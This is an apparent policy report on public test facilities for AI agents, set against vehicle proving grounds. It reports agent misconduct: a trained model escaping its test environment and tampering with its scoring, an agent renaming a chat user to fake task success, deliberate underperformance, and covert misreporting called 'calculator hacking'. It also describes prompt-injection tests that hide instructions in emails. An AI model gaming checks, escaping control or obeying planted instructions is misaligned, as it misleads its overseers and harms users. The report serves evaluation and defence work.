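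Tasks can leak when testers publish them or when somebody posts the solutions. Openness makes this more likely. Anthropic released one of its incident transcripts so that others could build on its analysis, but text on the public web can end up in training data.

Tests for AI agents are also hard to keep secret. Anthropic's guidance for hacking tests allows one outside connection, to the model, which normally runs on the developer's computers. The developer therefore receives every task its model attempts. A held-out test, which the tester keeps secret from developers, may stay secret only until its first use unless something prevents the developer from keeping the data. Carmakers also keep recordings of their track tests, but they still need a physical road to practise on.

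The UN's approach to motorway cut-ins carries over well. A tester can tell developers that agents will face forged invoices without revealing the names, sums or wording. If a developer responds by training its agent to check every change of bank details, the test has done some good.

Developers may also train models on the environments, which spreads any flaws in them. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which a model could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with the scoring of its own work. It had behaved much better before this training. Anthropic also reviewed the environments it was using in production and flagged more than 10% for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. A public facility with 500 environments and the same rate of flaws would distribute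 more than 50 faulty ones.

### A new version every few months

A car's test result applies to the software it was running that day. The lesson holds even more strongly for agents, because an agent's model and the software around it, including its instructions and tools, can each change without the other.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a common type of programming flaw on one set of tests. When other researchers put different software around the same model, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Somebody who had tested only the first arrangement would have known very little about the second.

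The models change quickly too. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Mythos 5.2 in November, with two versions in between, so a one-year certificate would have been out of date for most of its term.

Tests are much easier to repeat for AI agents than for cars. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software release, but a track team would need weeks to repeat all the earlier physical tests after every release. An agent's tester can run the whole set overnight whenever the model, the tools or the instructions change, and look for tasks that the agent used to complete but now fails.

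### Hidden abilities

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best case against relying on tests of this kind. A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, as the jump from 5% to 71% shows. A model might also do badly on purpose. Testers can give a model a chance to do harm while apparently unobserved, but good behaviour there proves little if the model realises it is being tested.

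Unlike AI models, cars don't have hidden abilities, such as driving at 500 mph, that testers may fail to bring out. On this view, the vehicle comparison is dangerous because it suggests that enough test runs in enough situations will show that a model is safe. Events since 2024 have strengthened this argument. In a later system card, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", because the incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain.

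Test tracks never proved cars safe either, but they were good for finding faults and screening out obviously bad cars. The public sites made their most expensive mistakes over money, confidentiality and who had the power to act on a result. A facility for agents could repeat all of them, however different agents are from cars. Hidden abilities also matter little to the firm that wants an agent to pay its invoices, because it already knows the agent can pay a bill and wants to know how often it pays the wrong one.

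The reply succeeds for ordinary work, but Barnett and Thiergart's objection still holds for the risk that a very capable model escapes its developers' control. A shared facility should therefore not offer a clean record as evidence that a model could not do serious harm.

### The cost of waiting

Others conclude from the AV record that caution kills people. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, begins by noting that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have created a federal framework for evaluating AVs and overridden some state rules. Both failed. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have prevented all the deaths, but argue that earlier and wider use of AVs would have saved many lives. They want Congress to stop states from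 regulating how companies develop and evaluate leading AI models.

The 278,000 figure is far too high an estimate of what was at stake. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. A fleet that had driven a hundred times as far could have prevented at most about 300 deaths, which would have been well worth doing but is about a tenth of one percent of 278,000.

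Frazier and Thierer also write as if the evidence for AVs had been clear in 2017. Google's test fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles by 2016, and Uber's fatal crash in Tempe had not yet happened. The good evidence came later, much of it from Phoenix, where the rules were light. That supports part of their argument, since nobody could have collected that evidence if every state had waited for proof first.

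They also argue that real-world results should decide how governments treat a technology. This requires results that outsiders can check, which most of Waymo's competitors do not publish. Such results are also lacking for AI agents, and a public test facility would help to supply them. The facility need not delay anyone unless a law makes passing its tests compulsory. Even then, if the tests run overnight, most of the delay would come from waiting for a slot and fixing any problems found.

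## The public testing of AI agents that exists today

Governments already pay for several things a shared test site for AI agents would need. Britain has experienced testers and free testing software, the United States lends researchers computers, and the European Union helps small companies test products. Universities and companies have built most of the mock offices and websites for testing agents.

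### Britain's testers and their free software

The UK AI Security Institute probably has the broadest experience of any public body in testing AI agents. It began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year, more than Michigan has spent on its test track in total.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff spend another week or two trying by hand to draw out the model's abilities. For the most serious findings, experts may work on a model for several weeks. The institute did not yet know how well the quick tests predict the slow ones' results. GoMentum's testers had the same problem with their simulator.

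The institute does not decide who may operate. It judged the science too young for its tests to certify a model as safe, and it relies on developers for access to models before release. Its strength is in publishing its findings, though it did so cautiously at first. In May 2024 it published results for four large models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could not tell whose models had failed. By 2026 it was naming models, including Claude Mythos 5.2.

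Its main service to developers is Inspect, the open-source software it uses to write its tests. A tester supplies a set of tasks, an agent to attempt them and a rule for scoring. Inspect runs the agent in a sealed container, records each step and applies the rule. Because the model is a separate setting, the tester can run the same tasks on models from rival companies. A new facility has little reason to write its own version. But Inspect is more like a track's cameras and timing equipment than its streets, so somebody still has to build the environments where agents are tested, such as the airline's booking page.

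### Hijacked agents in America

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in 2024, a fraction of the British budget. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that August to let the institute test their models before release.

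One of its published tests, which is directly relevant to the small firm with the invoices, used AgentDojo, a set of mock email, banking, travel and messaging services from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The tester hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, and checks whether the agent follows it. In January 2025 the American team, working with the British institute, attacked an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

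That model is long out of date, but the gap between 11% and 81% still matters to a planner, because a developer that had tested only against the published attacks would have thought its agent fairly safe. A public site that offers this kind of test therefore has to keep paying people to invent new attacks, just as a track has to keep changing its props.

In September 2025 CAISI published a harsher finding, that agents using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. CAISI needed no permission to test the DeepSeek model, because anyone could download it. The finding may well be right, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. It will therefore find it easier to criticise a Chinese company than an American one that has agreed to share unreleased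 models.

The US government may be taking over decisions about releasing AI models. A Senate bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An informal approval system has the power that Mcity's researchers lack, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell what a model had to do to pass. Singapore's readiness assessment for vehicles has the same weakness.

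### Europe's test facilities and legal sandboxes

The European Union has come closest to copying the public proving ground. In 2023, it and its member states began funding four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities, with more than €220 million over five years. A start-up can test a weeding robot in a real field with help from specialists, and small companies can get reduced prices.

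These facilities mainly do the first job, serving developers. They suit machines and specialised software better than an agent that works in a browser, and spreading €44 million a year over four industries and many countries leaves little for any one kind of test. But their founders chose to serve customers who cannot build their own test facilities, the same kind of customer that kept using the public vehicle tracks.

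The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, originally by August 2026. This kind of sandbox is a legal arrangement, unlike the isolated computer systems that testers also call sandboxes. A developer works on a product under a national authority's supervision, usually for free if the developer is a small company. If the developer follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the act during the trial.

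When a sandbox ends, the authority writes an exit report, which the developer can later use as evidence that its product complies with the law. That gives a sandbox some of CETRAN's influence over who may operate. A sandbox is much less likely to produce public findings, because the authority can publish the report only if the developer agrees, and a developer whose agent paid every forged invoice in a test would presumably refuse.

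### Public computers

The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot under the National Science Foundation in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers access to computing time, data and software. Federal agencies and technology companies contribute much of this. An official task force had estimated in 2023 that the full programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million for a centre to run the resource.

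A programme like this could host a thousand copies of a mock bank and run models that anyone can download. It cannot run the leading closed models, so a researcher who wants to test those still needs credits from the developer, which can see the tasks. Public computing therefore lowers the cost of testing without making the tester independent. It also does not produce test environments or decisions on its own.

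### Mock shops, desktops and offices

Most of the environments began as research projects. Carnegie Mellon University released WebArena in 2023, with working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing web pages. Its 812 tasks include finding an order and changing a product's details. Depending on the task, a program checks either the agent's answer or whether the site ended up in the right state.

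OSWorld, from the University of Hong Kong and partners, gives the agent a whole computer desktop and 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as a spreadsheet. A script then checks the resulting file or settings. People with computer training completed about 72% of the tasks. On WebArena, people completed 78%.

TheAgentCompany, also from Carnegie Mellon, simulates a small software firm with shared files, a chat system and colleagues played by language models. It has 175 tasks, many with checkpoints that let an agent earn partial credit. Half of a task's score depends on the share of points earned, and the agent gets the other half only if it completes the whole task. An agent that earns three of four points scores 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%.

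Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, made τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight. The agent has to follow the store's or airline's written policy. A program scores the agent by comparing the final database with the one a correct agent would have left. A later version, τ²-bench, adds a telephone company whose customers have to change settings on their own phones.

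| Environment | Best score near launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14% (2023) | 58% (January 2025) |
| OSWorld | 12% (2024) | 75% (March 2026, repaired version) |
| TheAgentCompany | 24% (2024) | 30% (2025) |
| τ²-bench, telephone company | 49% (June 2025) | 99% (December 2025) |

The later figures for WebArena and TheAgentCompany are old, and current models would almost certainly do much better. The telephone company test went from hard to nearly solved in six months. A public facility that spent two years building a single environment could easily open it after it had become too easy for the leading agents.

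A high score is also limited evidence about rare mistakes. By the 3/n rule, an agent that completed all 369 OSWorld tasks could still fail on up to about 0.8% of similar tasks, while the firm with the invoices needed fewer than one fraud in 50,000.

τ-bench has a useful way to measure reliability. Its makers run each task several times and calculate pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* tries at the same task, averaged over the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single tries in the shop, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or 2%. The agent must therefore have handled some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. A tester with a limited budget would learn more from new tasks than from many repeats of the old ones.

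### An agent that does nothing

The scoring programs have sometimes passed agents that should have failed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In those tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the database should stay unchanged. The program gave an agent that crashed the same score as one that politely refused. WebArena accepted "45 + 8 minutes" for a journey whose correct time was 63 minutes.

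A scoring program can also fail an agent for a solution that may be acceptable. In one airline task, the agent was supposed to refuse to change a basic economy ticket. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 instead proposed upgrading the customer's cabin and then changing the upgraded ticket, both of which the policy allowed. The program marked this as a failure. The customer would have been delighted, but the airline might have considered it either good service or a way around its rules. Somebody at the airline has to decide which before a program can score it properly.

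In TheAgentCompany, an agent could not find the colleague it needed to question on the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. A test that checked only whether a user with the right name had received the question could have counted this as success. The researchers noticed the renaming because they read the record of the agent's actions.

The repaired version of OSWorld, released in 2025, followed a review of about 300 reported problems. The research group Epoch AI still found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks. Some tasks depended on live websites that had changed. Epoch also found that an agent could do many of the tasks by writing code, with little use of the screen, so the score was a poor guide to how well it could use a desktop.

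The environments still serve developers well and produce findings that others can repeat. They are free, anyone can inspect them, and outsiders found these faults because the makers had published the tasks and scoring programs. But this openness also lets the tasks leak into training data, and university researchers get more credit for a new environment than for repairing an old one. Paying people to repair and replace tasks would be a sensible use of public money, and it would cost little compared with building a test track.

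### METR moves into Anthropic

Anthropic has begun to let outside testers work inside the company, whereas a public site requires developers to bring their models to it. In October 2026 it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. METR is supposed to see the evidence and publish its conclusions.

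The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. At the lowest level, an evaluator gets only what Anthropic selects for a narrow study and needs its approval to publish. At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. METR, so far the only evaluator at the top level, has the same right to publish and much greater access. Anthropic can still insist on removing information in categories agreed beforehand, and it makes the final decision on what belongs in them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

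METR had already shown that it would criticise its host. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because a staff survey was too small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On 20 October METR published another review, of the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions. 春夏冬 reports that METR again agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do serious harm. It gave much less credit to the safeguards, and doubted that Anthropic's method would have detected a high risk.

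Anthropic had the right to block that second review and did not use it. This speaks well of the company, but readers cannot assume that it will show the same restraint next time, or that a rival would. The new terms are better because they do not depend on a company's restraint.

They do not make the evidence public, however. On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say so, list much of what was missing and state its main conclusions freely. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot test other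 interpretations without seeing that evidence.

Redaction on that scale can be avoided. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The November subject was more sensitive because a rival could use details of how Anthropic speeds up its research. Evidence about whether an agent pays forged invoices would be far less useful to competitors.

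### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". He made the promise after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations and set a narrower task for each.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits and terms |
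|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, with a test of its monitoring systems planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
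| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms. Transluce's researchers will also report which requests for access OpenAI turned down, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of their report.

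Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale also think the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

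The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, but Altman promised more than a pilot. The right to publish refusals is still a valuable part of the deal. Publishing a refusal reveals none of the developer's secrets, and it lets readers know whether testers found nothing or were not allowed to look. A public test site could include the same right in every customer's contract.

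### Visitors on a private track

Embedding outside evaluators in an AI company is like sending a public inspector to Waymo's Arizona proving ground, where the developer still runs its own test site. For some dangers, this is the only sensible arrangement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Testers at an outside site also cannot see whether a company's monitors cover all of its agents or what staff do after an alarm, and vehicle testers could rarely see these things either.

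These arrangements also have practical disadvantages. OpenAI has four assessors examining four different subjects, and Anthropic has a separate arrangement, so buyers will not be able to compare the results. Smaller developers do not have a METR team on site. Assessors who hope to be invited back also have a reason to be lenient. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious pressure, but both sides already intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

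Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic also says that evaluators' money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government. Neither source exists yet, so 春夏冬 reports that it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations. It is also discussing a trial with METR and other nonprofits in which the nonprofits would use their own funds. A government that built a shared facility could fill part of this gap by paying for evaluators as well as computers.

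### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The White House has set the nearest deadline, 31 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor by then, under commitments that grew out of a voluntary accord in September 2026. They also agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

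This will create work for auditors but perhaps none for a shared site, because an auditor can read documents, interview staff and watch the company run its own tests. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI already presents its four assessors as meeting the accord. The company may therefore not need to buy anything more.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July, would go further by requiring independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

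A revised FRONTIER Act now competes with two stronger proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

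MONITOR would create the steadiest demand, but not much of it. Suppose each of the six companies in the accord released four advanced models a year. If each model needed the British institute's first two tiers of testing, at up to two weeks per tier, the regulator would have at most 96 weeks of testing a year, enough for about two teams. The regulator would be a dependable customer, which the vehicle tracks never had. But six developers with their own test environments could not keep a large facility busy, and the regulator might send its staff to the developers instead.

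Liability could bring in more customers than licensing. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties through unintended actions. A developer facing a claim over a stolen payment would want to prove it had tested for forged invoices, and its insurer would probably trust an outside test more than the developer's own. But the act is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Michigan's planners also expected federal support, and a site that borrowed money in anticipation of this bill could have to start repaying the loan long before any insurer asked for a test.

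## Planning a shared test environment for AI agents

Suppose a county wants an AI agent to handle its purchasing. The agent would handle about 20,000 tasks a year, reading requests from staff, comparing quotes, placing orders and paying invoices. Before giving it access to the bank account, the county wants evidence that the agent makes an unauthorised payment in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. A payment is unauthorised if it breaks the county's rules on payees, amounts or approvals.

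At that rate the agent could still make up to 20 unauthorised payments a year, so passing the test would justify only a cautious start, with an official approving each payment. The county is fictional, but thousands of real public bodies buy things in much the same way, and few could afford to build good tests on their own.

### 1. Choose the main job

A shared facility could rent test time to the companies that sell purchasing agents, help public bodies decide which agents to use, or study the agents and publish the findings. Renting out test time brings in fees but depends on developers, who may prefer their own test environments. Research is the easiest of the three to start, but a county choosing an agent may never read the findings.

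Helping public bodies decide suits this example best, because a government that buys agents can act on the results without a new law, by refusing to buy an agent that fails. The Institute for Progress's *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, a proposal from about 2022, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test AI systems that federal agencies buy. An agency would submit a packet describing each system's purpose, its training data and the people it affects. Specialists would then choose suitable tests and write a report card covering the results, the system's limits and how to monitor it in use.

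The proposal rejects a uniform set of tests, which is sensible when one system screens benefit claims and another guides visitors around a national park. But if three companies are bidding for the same county purchasing contract, their systems should face the same tests, or the county can't compare them.

The planner should ask the county's head of purchasing whether the county would still buy an agent that failed its tests. If so, the facility is not helping anyone decide.

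### 2. Find users and running costs before building

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into a "CAISI+". Another Federation paper, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, proposes a privately run, federally funded laboratory in a small or a full version. It uses the budget of the Software Engineering Institute, an existing centre, as a comparison for the full version.

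| Facility | Yearly cost | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million, after $155–275 million for setup | 80–150 technical staff |
| National AI laboratory, small version | A few tens of millions of dollars | Dozens of staff |
| Software Engineering Institute | About $130 million | About 700 staff |

The institute's figures come to roughly $186,000 per employee. At that rate, a team of 20 to build and run purchasing tests would cost about $3.7 million a year. Ten large public bodies could cover this by paying $370,000 each. CAISI+ would cost far more because it would also do work that purchasing tests don't require, studying dangers such as biological weapons and protecting unreleased models from foreign governments.

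Hiring staff may be harder than raising money. According to the laboratory proposal, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. A privately run laboratory can pay more than the civil service, but recent ones have taken about 18 months to set up. A purchasing facility can avoid part of this problem because it needs experienced fraud investigators and software testers more than it needs leading AI researchers.

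If public bodies can't pay for everything, the planner could turn to a general government grant or a pooled fund. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for treating AI tests as a public good, like the measurement standards NIST maintains, with a law to protect testers from the companies they test. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independently run fund whose assessors must meet requirements such as a record of similar work and good security. Such a fund keeps developers from choosing their own assessors, but they could still stop contributing.

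Letters of support are a bad sign if no signed contract follows. Michigan's track had many supporters. A planner who has only letters should rent computers and test one agent for one county before hiring 20 people.

### 3. Build the replicas from records

The county's records already contain much of the information needed to plan the facility. They show which systems a purchase passes through, how often suppliers change their bank details, and which mistakes the staff have made. The planner can use these records to decide which replica services to build first, probably an inbox, a few suppliers' order pages, the accounting system and the bank.

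Records of how people use agents in general are a poor substitute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 actions by its customers' agents. Nearly half involved software engineering, while finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent, so a facility that copied this pattern would test programming far more than purchasing. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A purchasing agent's irreversible actions include sending payments, so the bank replica deserves more care than the page where the agent looks up prices.

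The scoring has to cover more than whether the right goods arrived. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through typed commands, recommends evaluating authorisation, containment, reversibility and side effects together with success. An agent that buys the right road salt at a good price but approves its own request should fail the test.

People are harder to simulate than web pages. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. A simulated supplier may therefore give the missing order number at once, where a real one would send an angry email without it. A simulated fraudster may give up too easily.

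*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Simulated customers were least accurate at representing speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a county whose suppliers write in many varieties of English should be especially careful when using them.

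*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes using real people throughout, with a central test site and large panels of remote participants. For thousands of runs, that would be slow and expensive. It would be cheaper to have models play the suppliers in most runs and repeat perhaps 300 conversations with people, which would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI agents interact, has invited work on the same trade-off between scale and realism.

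Some suppliers will soon use their own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a shared sandbox where several organisations test their agents together and see the results. Until suppliers agree to take part, the county can have copies of its own agent stand in for theirs. This is less valid, according to the paper, and copies of the same agent may miss the same problems.

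A blind comparison can show whether the replicas are good enough. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 120,000 records of employees using its coding agent. One model simulated the replies that the agent's tools would have given, and another had to pick the real run from a pair. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original record, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services. The same model played both simulator and judge, so the judge may have missed flaws that a person would see. The county's purchasing officers could judge instead, and if they can easily pick out the simulated invoices, the agent probably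 can too.

### 4. Compare the tests with supervised use

The safest way to check the tests is to replay old purchases. The agent sees everything that came before an official's decision, then makes its own decision, and no money is spent. Williams and colleagues used a version of this method to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, then compared the forecasts with the model's behavior after release.

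Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was more accurate than assuming no change. Over all 20 kinds, it was more accurate for only 11.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. If the county's figure of one in 1,000 were too low by the same factor, the real rate would be about one in 50, or 400 unauthorised payments a year.

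The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay system and the real one, and much less from changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest remaining error would have been an estimated 2.5-fold. This is a reason to fund accurate replicas before adding more tasks.

Replays also look less like tests. When the researchers asked a model to sort runs into tests and real use, it labelled about 5% of both the real conversations and the replays as tests, compared with about 99% or more of the conventional tests. A purchasing agent gets fewer clues that it is being tested from the county's old emails than from invented messages about "Acme Supplies".

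A replay can't show how a supplier would respond to the agent's decision, so the next stage is supervised use. The agent prepares each payment and an official approves or blocks it. Three months would cover about 5,000 tasks. At one unauthorised payment per 1,000 tasks, the officials should expect to block about five. At that rate, there is less than a 1% chance of twelve or more, so if the officials blocked that many, the county would have good reason to distrust the test.

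Common mistakes show sooner whether the replica is missing something. If the agent chose the wrong budget code in 4% of test tasks and 12% of real ones, the county would know within days. Officials also miss mistakes, especially after approving 80 payments a day for two months. To check for this, the county can add 20 deliberately wrong payments to the queue. If officials stop only 16, they are probably missing some of the agent's mistakes as well.

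Short tasks may also miss problems that build up over time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that collections of automatically graded tasks can overestimate or underestimate progress, and recommends adding long, realistic projects. One such project, building a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software), took weeks of agent time. The county's version could be a month of simulated purchasing, including the rush to spend leftover money before the budget year ends. A single run gives almost no information about how often a problem occurs, but somebody reading the record may notice the agent gradually overspending.

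If officials keep blocking kinds of payment that never appeared in the tests, the facility should stop adding runs and fix its test scenarios. Comparing blocked payments with the test scenarios will probably be the first thing cut when money is short, because the facility can still produce scores without it.

### 5. Keep some tests secret

Public tasks leak into training data, but if every task is secret, a company that fails has little chance to check whether the test was fair. The shared environment therefore needs both kinds, perhaps 200 public tasks for practice and a larger held-out set for scoring.

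NIST has started a programme that could hold the secret part of the test. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers submit a dataset and a task that others cannot see, and developers submit models to be tested on them. As a data provider, the county would learn how the leading models handle its invoices. The programme launched in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests concern quantum dots, genomics and video events. None resembles purchasing, and testing an agent among replica services requires more than a hidden dataset. Still, asking NIST to add a purchasing test would be much cheaper than founding a new institution.

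The AI Security Institute uses one set of tasks to work out how to get the best performance from a model and a separate set to score it. If it used the same tasks for both, testers might adjust their instructions until the model did well on those particular tasks. The county's facility should also use separate sets if its staff help developers set up their agents.

Secret tests become less useful each time they are used. *Terminal Agents* suggests regenerating tasks and keeping records that testers can replay. Software can change the names, sums and dates in an invoice almost for free, but this only varies an existing situation, and people still have to write new ones.

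Suppose an agent passes 99% of 400 old secret tasks and 93% of 400 new ones. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so the old tasks have probably leaked, or the new ones are harder. Testing an agent that has seen neither set would help show which explanation is right.

### 6. Fix the number of runs

To show with 95% confidence that the agent makes an unauthorised payment in fewer than one task in 1,000, the facility needs 2,995 independent runs without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, rounded up). The 3/n rule gives 3,000.

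Real test runs are rarely independent. Suppose the staff write each situation in ten variants, with different suppliers and sums, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. If one variant fails, each of the other nine then has about a 30% chance of failing too. Failures come in batches, so a given failure rate produces fewer separate chances to notice a problem. The adjustment is:

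- 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7
- 2,995 × 3.7 = about 11,100 runs

This figure is cautious because it is roughly the most runs that a correlation of 0.3 can require. But 0.3 is an assumption, and a correlation of 0.6 would require about 19,200 runs. The facility can estimate the correlation by running the same groups with a weaker agent that fails more often, though a better agent may fail in a different pattern.

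The 11,100 runs need about 1,110 situations. Running each situation only once would take 2,995 situations but only 2,995 runs. Using variants is cheaper if a new situation costs more than about four times as much as a run, which is likely when a person has to write and check it. At this correlation, though, the test would still need about 900 situations, however many variants each one had.

Computing is probably a small part of the cost. At a guessed $2 per run, 11,100 runs would cost about $22,000, while writing 1,110 situations at three hours each would take one person about two years.

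A rule that allows no failures can reject good agents. An agent that fails a tenth as often as the standard allows would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 independent runs. If the facility allows one failure and increases the number of runs to about 4,740, it keeps the same 95% confidence and rejects such an agent only 8% of the time. The facility has to choose between these rules before testing begins, because if runs are added after the first failure, the result is weak evidence. The AI Security Institute goes further and has staff review the methods and a draft of the report before they start work on the model.

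#### The missing frequencies

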